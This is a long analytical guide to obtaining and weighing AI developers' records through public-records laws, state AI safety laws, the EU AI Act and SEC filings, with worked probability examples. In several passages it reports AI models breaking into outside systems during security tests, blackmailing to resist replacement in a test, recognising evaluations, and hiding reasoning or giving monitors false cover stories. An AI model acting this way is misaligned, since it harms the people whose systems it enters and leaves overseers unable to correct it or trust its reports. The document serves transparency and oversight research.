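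The framework's text has the best chance of release, provided the government cannot justify classifying it. If it can, that exemption alone is enough to withhold the text, despite the weaknesses in the government's other two grounds.

### The state of the case

Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the exemptions as of 6 November, so the government's reasons for secrecy were still only assertions. Each side would usually ask next for judgment without a trial. The government would file sworn statements explaining each exemption, and Protect Democracy could respond. Only 60 pages are in dispute, so the judge could also read them privately in little time.

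The group has already lost part of what it wanted. It asked for the records by the end of September, in time to inform Congress's decision on the cybersecurity law and outside evaluators' work on new models. A release in 2027 would still help historians and lawyers, but developers will have put several more models through the process by then.

### The Commerce Department's testing centre

The Protect Democracy case does not cover the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the agency most likely to hold detailed test results. CAISI evaluates frontier models under agreements with their developers. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which is part of the Commerce Department but separate from BIS.

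CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, signed its first such agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. Each gave the institute access to major new models before and after release. NIST called each one a memorandum of understanding, but that name does not determine its legal form. Federal law has a special category for joint work between a government laboratory and a company, the cooperative research and development agreement. The statute, 15 U.S.C. § 3710a, defines it as an agreement in which the laboratory supplies staff, equipment or other resources, but no money, and the company supplies resources of its own towards specified research.

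An agreement in which a developer supplies a model and CAISI supplies the testers could fit that definition, whatever it is called. But NIST required formal cooperative research agreements from the members of its AI Safety Institute Consortium, a much larger group of companies and researchers. Its choice of a different name for the two memoranda is therefore some evidence that it intended a different kind of agreement. Any later agreement may also take another form.

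The distinction matters because cooperative research agreements come with their own secrecy rules:

- The agency must not disclose confidential commercial information that it obtains from the company. This rule has no time limit.
- The agency may protect information that the joint research produces for up to five years, including from FOIA. The information must be of a kind that would count as confidential if the company had supplied it.

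The five-year rule could therefore cover CAISI's own test results. Without it, a developer would struggle to keep those results secret under Exemption 4, because CAISI produced them. If CAISI found in January 2026 that a model could carry out a particular cyberattack, it could withhold that finding until January 2031, provided the agreement qualified and the finding counted as confidential. The model would be long obsolete by then.

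But the rule applies only to cooperative research agreements, and it says the agency "may" protect the information, so officials can choose to publish. The institute published some results under the first memoranda. In late 2024, it and its British counterpart released joint evaluations of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Those reports gave scores on named tests, including tests of hacking and biology, and both companies continued to cooperate.

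Whether the rule covers CAISI's current work depends on the text of each agreement, especially whether it cites § 3710a and what it says about publishing results. Requesting only the agreements would be a sensible first step, since they are probably short and are easier to release than an evaluation.

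## Filings that developers must make: safety reports and securities filings

CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute can test a model only if its developer agrees, but developers have less choice about two other kinds of record. Safety laws in California, New York and the EU require them to report on catastrophic risks and serious accidents, and American securities law requires a company selling shares to the public to describe its business and the risks it faces. Safety authorities don't publish most of the detailed reports, but a company's final statements to investors must be public so that people can read them before buying.

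### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

These large developers must publish a "frontier AI framework", which describes how they decide whether a model could cause a catastrophe, how they protect unreleased models from theft and how they respond to incidents. Whenever they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a transparency report that summarises their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. A risk is catastrophic if the model could foreseeably contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of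 damage. The incident must be of a listed kind, such as a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or evading its developer's control.

Developers write these documents themselves and may redact them to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. If they do, they must describe the kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The description is a little like a Vaughn index, but only the state's Attorney General can sue a developer for redacting too much.

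Two further kinds of report go to the state's Office of Emergency Services:

- The developer must summarise any assessment of catastrophic risk from its own internal use of its models. It does this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses.
- It must report any "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it.

The summaries on internal use would probably interest alignment researchers most, because they can cover models the public does not know about. If a developer were understating its best model's abilities, these summaries might well contain the evidence. But section 22757.13(f) makes both kinds of report, along with certain employees' whistleblower reports, "exempt from the California Public Records Act". A requester therefore cannot argue that the public interest favours release, as they could under that Act's general balancing clause.

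From 1 January 2027 the office must send the Legislature and the governor an annual report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the incidents it has reviewed. The report must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets or security. Because so few companies are above the revenue threshold, the report may contain little more than a count of incidents. The law does not require any summary of the internal-use assessments.

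The count could also be low because the definition of an incident is narrow. The theft of a model counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer to escape monitoring counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. In 2026 Anthropic's models broke into real organisations' computers during security tests. There were no reported injuries, and Anthropic found no attempt to evade oversight, so SB 53 probably did not require a report.

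Californian officials may pass incident reports to the federal government, and the state exemption does not bind federal agencies. A requester could then ask for the federal copy under FOIA. The agency would probably claim Exemption 4, but it would have to consider whether it could release part of the report.

### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, after agreeing with lawmakers to amend it along the lines of SB 53. The amended Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, so no developer had been required to report under it as of December 2026.

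Large developers will have to publish information about their safety protocols and report any incident to the state within 72 hours of determining that it occurred. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee the developers and issue annual reports.

Section 87(2) of New York's Freedom of Information Law lets the office withhold company information whose release would cause "substantial injury to the competitive position" of the business, records whose release could endanger someone's life or safety, and anything that another state or federal statute exempts. The competitive-injury test resembles the federal test that the Supreme Court abandoned in *Argus Leader*, so it makes it easier for requesters to get records than the current federal rule does.

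### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. Every provider must publish a summary of the content it used for training. A provider whose model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training used more than 10^25 computing operations, must also test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office.

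The details are in a voluntary code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused. A company that signs the safety chapter must give the AI Office its full safety framework and a "model report" on each new model, normally by the time it releases the model. In the report, the company explains its risk assessment and why it considers the risk acceptable. The public gets at most a summarised version, and only where publication is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk.

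Under Article 55(3) of the Act, the AI Office must treat what it receives "in accordance with the confidentiality obligations set out in Article 78". Article 78 requires officials to protect trade secrets, investigations and security interests. People can still request documents under Regulation 1049/2001, but Article 78 gives the Commission another reason to claim that regulation's exceptions. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk, but the Act doesn't require it to summarise incident reports for the public.

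The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, run its own evaluation of a model, order the provider to restrict or withdraw the model, and impose fines. Providers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission's November 2025 proposal to postpone the Act's rules on high-risk systems did not change these dates.

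The three regimes differ considerably in speed and in the size of their penalties:

| Law | Deadline for reporting an incident | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act and code | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

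A developer with €20 billion in annual revenue could therefore face an EU fine of up to €600 million. California's penalty would hardly affect such a company's finances, though a lawsuit by the Attorney General could damage its reputation.

### The argument over secrecy

California's constitution requires lawmakers to justify any new limit on access to public records. In section 6 of SB 53, the Legislature justified the limit by saying that publishing what the reports "may contain" could endanger the public or make an incident harder to deal with.

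This concern is reasonable because an incident report might explain exactly how a model got past its monitoring, and another developer's systems could have the same weakness. Developers might also write less if they expected every report to become public, although the law would still require them to report.

The Legislature exempted the reports from disclosure entirely because of what they "may" contain. But officials could redact the dangerous details and release the rest, such as the date, the developer, the model and the type of harm. SB 53 already lets developers make such redactions in the documents they publish. California's DMV also posts collision reports from companies testing self-driving cars, with the companies' names. A collision report is less useful to an attacker than an account of a security failure, so the comparison better supports releasing basic facts about an incident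 than releasing the full report.

The exemption also fits awkwardly with the law's purpose. The Legislature found that public trust "would significantly benefit from access to information" about frontier capabilities. The California State Assembly's analysis described the bill as a "very light-touch approach" that relied on transparency to keep developers safe and accountable. For internal models, the law mostly makes developers transparent to officials, and the public has to trust those officials to read the reports and act on them.

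### Federal pre-emption

Federal law could still displace the state rules. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state law. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, and pre-emption would normally take an act of Congress.

In October 2026 someone leaked a draft federal bill that Anthropic had written. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought it was not clearly better than no bill, given how much state law it would have pre-empted. Pre-emption was therefore still a proposal in late October. If Congress moved incident reporting to a federal agency, public access to the reports would depend on FOIA and any secrecy clause in the new law.

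California could also stop receiving incident reports even if federal law doesn't pre-empt SB 53. The act lets the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting scheme instead, even if no reports under that scheme go to California.

### Why statements to investors carry liability

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must file a registration statement with the SEC, usually on Form S-1. Most of it is the prospectus, the document that investors read. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy the shares can sue if the registration statement misstated a material fact or left out one needed to keep it from being misleading. They do not have to prove the company meant to deceive them. The Supreme Court described the company's liability in *Herman & MacLean v. Huddleston* (1983) as "virtually absolute, even for innocent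 misstatements".

Anthropic (2026) priced its initial public offering (IPO) that November at $83 a share. The offering covered 980 million shares, about 24 million of them sold by existing shareholders, for a total of about $81 billion. Damages under section 11 depend on how far the shares fall below the price the buyer paid or the offering price, whichever is lower. A serious misstatement in the prospectus could therefore cost Anthropic thousands of times more than SB 53's maximum penalty for a single violation.

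Developers can also be liable for what they say in blog posts and interviews. The general ban on securities fraud covers any misleading statement connected with the trading of shares, but investors who sue under it must show intent or recklessness. SB 53 also bans frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

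The SEC does not check whether a company's claims are true before allowing the company to sell securities. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus". Presto's filings show that a company can mislead investors despite the threat of liability.

### How companies write risk factors

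A prospectus must include "risk factors", the main reasons why the investment might go badly. Lawyers draft this section largely to protect the company, because investors who lose money will find it harder to argue that it misled them if it warned them about the problem. Leaving out a risk can be expensive and adding one costs very little, so the lists are long and full of the words "may" and "could". A warning that something could happen is therefore only weak evidence that the company expects it.

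Statements that something has already happened are better evidence, because they can be false. The courts have also discouraged companies from presenting real events as hypothetical ones. The Ninth Circuit, in *In re Alphabet* (2021), allowed investors to pursue claims that Google's parent had misled them by warning of possible privacy failures when it had already discovered one.

The SEC wants companies to avoid listing generic risks in the risk factors section, and requires a summary if the section is longer than 15 pages. Anthropic's section is about 94 pages in a filing of roughly 300, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that it has 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's IPO filing. The length partly reflects how unusual Anthropic's business is, but it is weak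 evidence of how dangerous the models are.

### What Anthropic told investors about its models

Anthropic's most direct statement about a dangerous capability is that its most capable models "have demonstrated" capabilities that could provide "meaningful assistance" to people trying to develop chemical, biological or other dangerous weapons (ABC News, *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk*, 2026). This is an admission about existing models, but Anthropic did not define "meaningful" or give a test result in the passage. The transparency reports that SB 53 requires are a better place to look for results.

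Other statements in the past or present tense concern the models' behaviour and Anthropic's control over them:

- Four of its models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity evaluations. One found a password, used it to get administrator access, collected more credentials, changed settings and read someone's personal information.
- AI models, including Anthropic's own, had shown behaviour resembling blackmail, including attempts to resist being shut down.
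- The models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, for example by concealing their objectives.
- People had got past the company's safeguards against misuse, which Anthropic called "incomplete".
- Claude was writing "a large and growing share" of Anthropic's code and doing more of its research, including safety research.

Much of the rest is conditional. Anthropic warned, for instance, that the whole insurance industry might not be able to cover a catastrophic AI accident, but did not say how likely such an accident is.

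The filing also told investors that AI could bring cures for major diseases "within reach" and change the economy more than industrialisation did. Anthropic was trying to sell shares, and courts often treat such broad enthusiasm as sales talk that no reasonable investor would rely on. These forecasts are therefore no better evidence of capability than the same words in an advertisement.

### Comparing the filing with Anthropic's public statements

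Anthropic had already told the public about the break-ins. It disclosed four incidents between 30 July and 9 September 2026 and published an assessment of them in September. According to Mills, Anthropic told investors it had found no evidence that the models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight. The September assessment is consistent with that account. It found no concealment, but judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. The assessment is more informative for researchers because it explains what went wrong.

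The blackmail was also already public. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, published in May 2025, described a test in which the model worked for a fictional company and was given information that an engineer planned to replace it. In one version of the test, the model resorted to blackmail in 84% of runs. The system card is far more useful than the warning to investors because it gives a measured rate and describes the setting.

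The public documents are again more specific about alignment testing. Anthropic told investors that its ability to measure how aligned its models are "may decline" as models get better at concealing their objectives. A related problem is that models can often tell when they are being tested. Anthropic gave figures for this in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which a LessWrong post analysed in November 2026 (cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). Investigators examined the model's internal activity during automated behavioural tests. In 43% of the transcripts, they found signs that it treated the situation as a test and that this affected a concrete choice. The figure was 32% to 36% for three earlier models.

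This does not mean that 43% of the test results are wrong. cheema points out that Anthropic gave little indication of whether the model behaved better or worse when it suspected a test, or by how much. Still, the figures suggest that the problem described in the risk factor was already present and growing, so "may decline" is rather mild. The surrounding text did give investors some warning that models had become better at concealment.

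The difference in tone is clearest on human extinction. Anthropic wrote in its prospectus that "concerns have been raised", inside the company and elsewhere, that advanced AI could pose existential risks. According to Nolan, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, an estimate the prospectus does not include.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, argues that the company played down the danger "quite a lot" and treated alignment as an ordinary business problem. Mills calls the same document "unusually candid". These judgements are compatible because Mills compared Anthropic with other companies going public, while Mowshowitz judged the filing against the seriousness of the risk and Anthropic's own sense of mission. Mowshowitz's comparison is more relevant to whether Anthropic used milder language with investors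 than elsewhere, and it supports the view that it did. But Amodei's estimate is an opinion about the future of AI and does not measure what any model can do.

In these examples, Anthropic gave investors and the general public much the same facts about capabilities, and its technical publications usually contained more of them. The filing is useful mainly as confirmation, because the company repeated those facts in a document it could be sued over.

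A voluntary review provides a better example of a private document changing an outsider's view. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, read Anthropic's internal risk report of August 2026 and published its conclusions six days before the S-1. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made the reviewers think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

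This gap between public and private evidence concerns Anthropic's safeguards rather than the models' abilities. Anthropic could have blocked or redacted the review but did neither. The reviewers had seen only the report, so they could not check it against the company's underlying records.

### How the SEC's letters become public

Before a company can sell its shares, SEC staff review the registration statement and send the company comments. They may ask it to support a claim, explain a technical term or rewrite a vague risk factor. The company answers in writing and usually amends the filing. For an AI developer, this correspondence could be the closest thing in securities law to a regulator's meeting notes, except that both sides wrote it themselves.

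The SEC publishes its comment letters and companies' responses on EDGAR, its free online database of company filings, so nobody has to file a records request to read them. It started doing so in May 2005, after requesters had "inundated" its staff with FOIA requests for the letters, according to FindLaw's *SEC Staff Announces Plan to Publicly Release Comment Letters and Responses*. The SEC originally waited at least 45 days after finishing a review before publishing the letters. Since January 2012, it has waited at least 20 business days (SEC, 2011).

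SEC staff comments are limited as evidence because they are the staff's views on one filing, not official findings by the SEC. A company can also ask the staff to keep parts of its replies confidential, as Mondaq mentions. If someone then requests those parts under FOIA, the company has to justify keeping them confidential.

The SEC declared Anthropic's registration statement effective on 18 November 2026. If the review ended that day, the letters could appear from about 17 December. They might show whether the staff asked Anthropic for evidence about its models' abilities, or told it to say that something had happened rather than that it may happen. The staff may have asked mostly about accounting and the company's complicated share structure.

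Earlier drafts of the filing can help too. Anthropic submitted its first draft confidentially on 1 June, almost two months before it disclosed the first break-ins. A company must publish its confidential drafts at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offering to investors, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Comparing the June draft with the October filing would show how Anthropic's warnings changed after its models broke into real systems.

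In June 2026, OpenAI also submitted confidential paperwork for an initial public offering, according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026). Later news coverage shows no sign of a public version, so OpenAI's statements to investors cannot yet be compared with its public claims. If OpenAI abandons the offering, the draft may never be published.

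## What the cases have in common and how much a record can prove

Four of the 12 cases below revealed a capability gap, meaning that the company had claimed more in public than the records supported. These were Tesla's call with California's DMV, Evolv's scanner, Presto's drive-through assistant and Theranos's blood tests. The other cases revealed a difference over policy or law, or no gap.

| Case | Who wrote the record | Technical content | How it became public | Gap shown | Consequence |
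|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla's call with the DMV, 2021 | A DMV official | Automation level and a reliability target | Records request, apparently with a failed redaction | Capability | Press coverage; the later charges relied on Tesla's website |
| Tesla's Bay Area robotaxis, 2025 | Tesla staff and officials | Almost none | Journalists obtained emails | Law (missing permits) | Press coverage |
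| Waymo's permit application | Waymo | Detailed | Disputed parts stayed secret | None visible | Court order against release |
| Evolv's scanner | A university test centre | Detection rates | Records request and a clerical error | Capability | FTC settlement, no fine |
| Presto's assistant | Presto and the SEC | Share of orders needing people | Compulsory filings and an SEC order | Capability | SEC order, no fine |
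| Theranos's laboratory | Federal inspectors | Failure rates on quality checks | The agency released its report | Capability | Voided test results; evidence at trial |
| Boeing's 737 MAX file | Mostly Boeing | Detailed | Mostly withheld | None visible | The requester lost in court |
| OpenAI and the European Commission | OpenAI and officials | Very little | Records requests | Policy | Press coverage during talks on the AI Act |
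| Ministers' meetings in Australia and Britain | Mostly officials | Very little | Records requests | None on capability | Press coverage |
| Britain's AI Security Institute | Government testers | Success rates and specific failures | The institute published them | None | Most developers kept submitting models |
| White House framework | Officials | None in the index | A lawsuit produced an index | None | Case unresolved |
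| Anthropic's prospectus | Anthropic | Some, with few figures | Compulsory filing | None on capability | Investors received warnings they could sue over |

### Which records contained evidence of capability

In each of the four capability cases, someone had looked into how well the product worked. DMV officials asked Tesla's software director for an engineer's view, testers carried knives through Evolv's scanner, inspectors read Theranos's quality-control data, and the SEC investigated Presto. The records of ministers' meetings were mostly about investment, copyright and the wording of laws. Ministers deciding whether to change a law rarely need an error rate, and companies often send policy staff to these meetings.

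The type of product could also explain the pattern. Tesla, Evolv, Presto and Theranos each sold something with one main job, and failure is easy to define for a weapons scanner. Most of the ministerial records concern companies that make general-purpose models, which have no single measure of success. But the AI Security Institute tests general-purpose models and still reports success rates, so the audience does seem to matter, though one institute is weak evidence.

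Several cases don't fit the pattern well. The DMV asked Waymo detailed technical questions, but a judge blocked the release of the disputed answers. Boeing misled the FAA, one of the most technical regulators, about MCAS. New York's subway trial could not measure how many weapons the scanner missed. At a meeting with a commissioner's political staff, OpenAI made a claim about ChatGPT's refusals. A technical audience therefore makes a written capability claim more likely, but the claim may still be false or secret.

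### When a difference is a capability gap

Private and public statements often differ for innocent reasons. To call a difference a capability gap, a reader needs to establish five things:

- **The same system and version.** OpenAI's paper for the European Commission described GPT-3, although the company had already trained GPT-4.
- **The same date, or close to it.** A software update can make an honest statement wrong within weeks.
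- **The same measure.** Presto's "non-intervention" rate did not measure how much of the work the AI did.
- **An identified speaker who would know.** A software director's answer about reliability is worth more than a lobbyist's.
- **A public claim specific enough to be false.** Evolv's "Weapons-Free Zones" meets this condition, but its later "Safer Zones" barely does.

The Evolv test comes closest to meeting all five. The Tesla memo does fairly well, but Musk had made a forecast, and the call took place almost ten months before his deadline. The memo could therefore show that Tesla's engineers did not support the forecast, but not that the forecast was wrong.

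A difference that fails one of these conditions can still be worth reporting, as OpenAI's lobbying and Tesla's missing permits were.

### How a record can mislead

Even a record that seems to meet all five conditions can be wrong. An official taking hurried notes may change the meaning of a claim, for example by shortening "not reliable yet" to "not reliable". If a briefing repeats the company's press release, a reader who treats them as two sources counts the same claim twice.

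The developer may also be honestly mistaken. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company searched roughly 141,000 transcripts and found three cases in which its models had broken into real systems. It disclosed them on 30 July. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, staff realised that the search had missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth incident, from January. An official who asked on 30 July how many incidents there had been would have recorded an honest but wrong answer. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

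Redaction probably makes ministerial meetings look less technical than they were. Exemptions for trade secrets and confidential information apply most naturally to technical passages, so officials tend to remove those first and leave the names, the agenda and the policy requests. Redaction can't explain the whole pattern, though. The officials who prepared Australia's ministers for Anthropic's visit wrote "Nil" under "Data referenced", and nothing there had been redacted.

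News coverage adds another bias, because journalists have little reason to report meeting notes that match a company's public claims. Suppose requesters obtain notes from 100 meetings. Five accurately record a contradiction with a public claim, and three more seem to show one only because of a careless paraphrase. If journalists write about those eight and ignore the other 92, readers will think that contradictions are normal. Three of the eight stories will also be wrong, even though only 3% of the notes contained this mistake.

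### How far a memo should change a reader's mind

A likelihood ratio measures the strength of evidence by comparing how probable the evidence would be if a claim were true with how probable it would be if the claim were false. The numbers in this example are invented, but the situation resembles Tesla's.

A car company's chief executive has promised a driverless car by the end of the year. A reader thinks there is a 50% chance that the promise is badly overstated. The reader then sees a regulator's memo in which the company's software director rejects the promise.

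Suppose that if the promise is overstated, there is a 60% chance that the director would reject it and an official would record the rejection. If the promise is sound, suppose the chance is 10%, which allows for an overcautious engineer or a careless note. The likelihood ratio is then 60% divided by 10%, or 6.

The reader updates a belief by multiplying its odds by this ratio. A 50% chance is odds of 1 to 1, so the new odds are 6 to 1, a probability of 6/7, or about 86%.

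Now suppose the company can avoid applying for a permit by sounding modest. The director then has a reason to play down the car even if it is nearly ready. A modest answer becomes more likely whether the car is good or poor, but the increase is much larger for a good car. If the chances become 70% for a poor car and 35% for a good one, the ratio falls to 2, and the reader should end up at 67%.

| Belief that the promise is overstated, before the memo | After the memo, with no reason to understate | After the memo, with a reason to understate |
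|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60% | 33% |
| 50% | 86% | 67% |
| 80% | 96% | 89% |

A reader might start with an 80% chance that the promise is unsound because the executive, like Musk, had already missed the same forecast. The company's motive makes little difference to that reader. It matters much more to someone who began by trusting the executive, because at 33% that person should still think the promise is probably sound.

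Moore's answer to the DMV probably belongs somewhere between the two columns, because Tesla gained only a little from disowning Musk's forecast.

An admission is stronger evidence when it hurts the company with the people hearing it. Presto told investors that people were handling most of its orders, which it had no commercial reason to invent. If a company with a sound product has only a 2% chance of making such an admission, and a company without one still has a 60% chance, the likelihood ratio is 30. A reader who began 50% confident that the product was unsound should then be about 97% confident.

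A test can make up for the weakening of a memo by a suspect motive. Suppose officials also watch the car fail to finish a drive, which has a 90% chance of happening if the promise is overstated and a 30% chance if it is sound, a ratio of 3. Multiplying that by the weakened memo's ratio of 2 gives 6 again, which brings the reader back to 86%. But the ratios can be multiplied only if the failed drive is separate evidence. If the company staged a poor demonstration to avoid the permit, the reader would be counting the same motive twice.

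### Why a blank page proves little

The same arithmetic applies to redactions. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that a developer told officials about a dangerous ability it had kept from the public. Officials would almost certainly black out that passage, say with 95% probability, but they would also black out, say, 90% of ordinary technical passages to protect trade secrets. A redaction is therefore only about 1.06 times as likely if the passage describes a dangerous ability, so seeing one should move the reader from 10% to about 10.5%.

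People have sometimes managed to see what officials had hidden. The technology companies' letters that the European Commission first refused to release were about regulation and investment, and one Australian department withheld a sentence about Anthropic's data-centre plans. In the Theranos case, the redactions hid references to the device that was failing its checks, and in the DMV case they hid Moore's rejection of Musk's forecast. Two of these four cases therefore involved information relevant to a product's performance, but both times it was about a weakness.

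A redacted page is more informative when someone who has read the withheld text describes it. A Vaughn index gives some description, but the agency that wants to withhold the records writes it. Outside reviewers have recently given better descriptions of what frontier developers keep private.

### Do frontier developers tell the public less than they know?

The clearest evidence comes from Anthropic's August 2026 report on the risks of its models, because the company wrote a public and a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares what the two versions said about AI's effect on the company's own research. In the public version, Anthropic described a significant speed-up, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low. It then added that "it seems plausible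 we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

The public and private versions have the same date, author and measure, and the public claim is specific, so the comparison is unusually direct. Of these cases, this one comes closest to an understated capability, but the difference is small. The public sentence matched Anthropic's central estimate and left out the company's doubts. METR, which had read the private version, calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

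Anthropic uses a factor of two as a warning threshold. Under its safety policy, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the threshold is met if the company's models are improving twice as fast as they did in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the cause. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but they thought those models might already have crossed the threshold. In early November Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but was giving a personal view, thought it already had.

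METR had by then spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff held some 15 interviews and studied internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. Their estimate from benchmark scores was 1.9, but other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. METR's baseline also differs slightly from the one in Anthropic's policy, so its "about twice" does not automatically mean "twice" under the policy.

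Comparing different measures from the same material could easily produce a much larger gap. Anthropic's staff estimated in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. Cotra argues that this is roughly consistent with a doubling of overall progress. Better algorithms are only one source of improvement, so they would have to arrive two to three times faster to double overall progress. Finding them takes both labour and computing power. If both matter equally and only labour speeds up, researchers would need to work four to nine times faster (the square of two to three), and faster still as they used up the easy discoveries.

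Outsiders cannot check METR's main conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of forecasts and bottlenecks. But METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were unsure what to make of it, so publishing it would not necessarily make the models look more capable.

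Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that they made METR's work harder to check and said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. The company's reason is plausible, since a method for improving models faster would be valuable to any competitor. But it is a stronger reason to withhold the method than to withhold only a result, such as a rate of progress.

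In METR's October review, private examples lowered Jurkovic and colleagues' opinion of Anthropic's monitoring. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher level of risk. Weak monitoring also affects how far outsiders can trust claims about capability, because a company may miss some of what its models do.

Private evidence does not always make a company look worse. METR (2026) read five passages that Anthropic had cut from a public report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work, and found that the report generally presented its evidence clearly. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all shared non-public material for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR said the companies had redacted nothing that mattered to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it noted. A review can also improve what the public sees. In May, METR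 (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and expected the company to revise the public version.

Critics doubt that METR is independent enough to judge Anthropic. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, points to friendships between the two staffs, a building that METR shares with some employees of AI companies, and Anthropic's power to end METR's access. METR has disclosed that one member of the November team had declined a job offer from Anthropic. METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of Anthropic's models. These ties would tend to make METR lenient, so they are a better reason to doubt its reassuring findings than its critical ones.

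Anthropic has also described its models' break-ins differently to different audiences. In a letter quoted by the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin, whose criticisms Mowshowitz reproduces, the company told Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not as "evidence of misaligned goals". Anthropic later walked the letter back. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, attributes the incidents to a security failure and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task.

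The accounts do not quite contradict each other, because a model can have both problems without having harmful goals of its own. If Anthropic wrote the letter first, it may also have learned more by the end of August. But anyone in Congress who read only the letter would have seen a milder account than the one on the company's website. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the company could have handled the letter better.

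*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports the most dramatic claims about unreleased models. More than two dozen people told Axios that Anthropic and OpenAI had models far more powerful than their public ones and had struggled to control them in internal tests. Some said the most advanced models hid their reasoning or gave monitors a false "cover story".

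Much of this is a difference between two sets of models, not a capability gap. The companies have not hidden that they have stronger models. Anthropic presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that used an unreleased version of Claude, and OpenAI credited an unreleased model with helping to solve hundreds of mathematical problems. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers an internal system called Model 2, which the company rated in July as slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5. That rating is consistent with "far more powerful" in November, because the companies had four months to train something better.

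The reports of hidden reasoning are more likely to point to a real gap, because they concern how the models behave and how well the companies can control them. But the speakers are anonymous, and they don't name a model or give a measured rate, so nobody can compare their accounts with the companies' published test results. The number of sources makes the concern hard to dismiss, though colleagues in the same internal debates may be repeating one another.

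Neither company's reply establishes how capable the models are. OpenAI told Mills that its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even if that put it at a disadvantage. It noted that it had delayed training a recent model to improve security.

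## How researchers and journalists can request and use these records

The best starting point for a request is a developer's public claim about a particular system. The requester should save a dated copy, because companies rewrite their websites, as Evolv did with "Weapons-Free Zones". The requester should then find out whether the developer met officials around the time it made the claim.

### Finding the meeting and the right body

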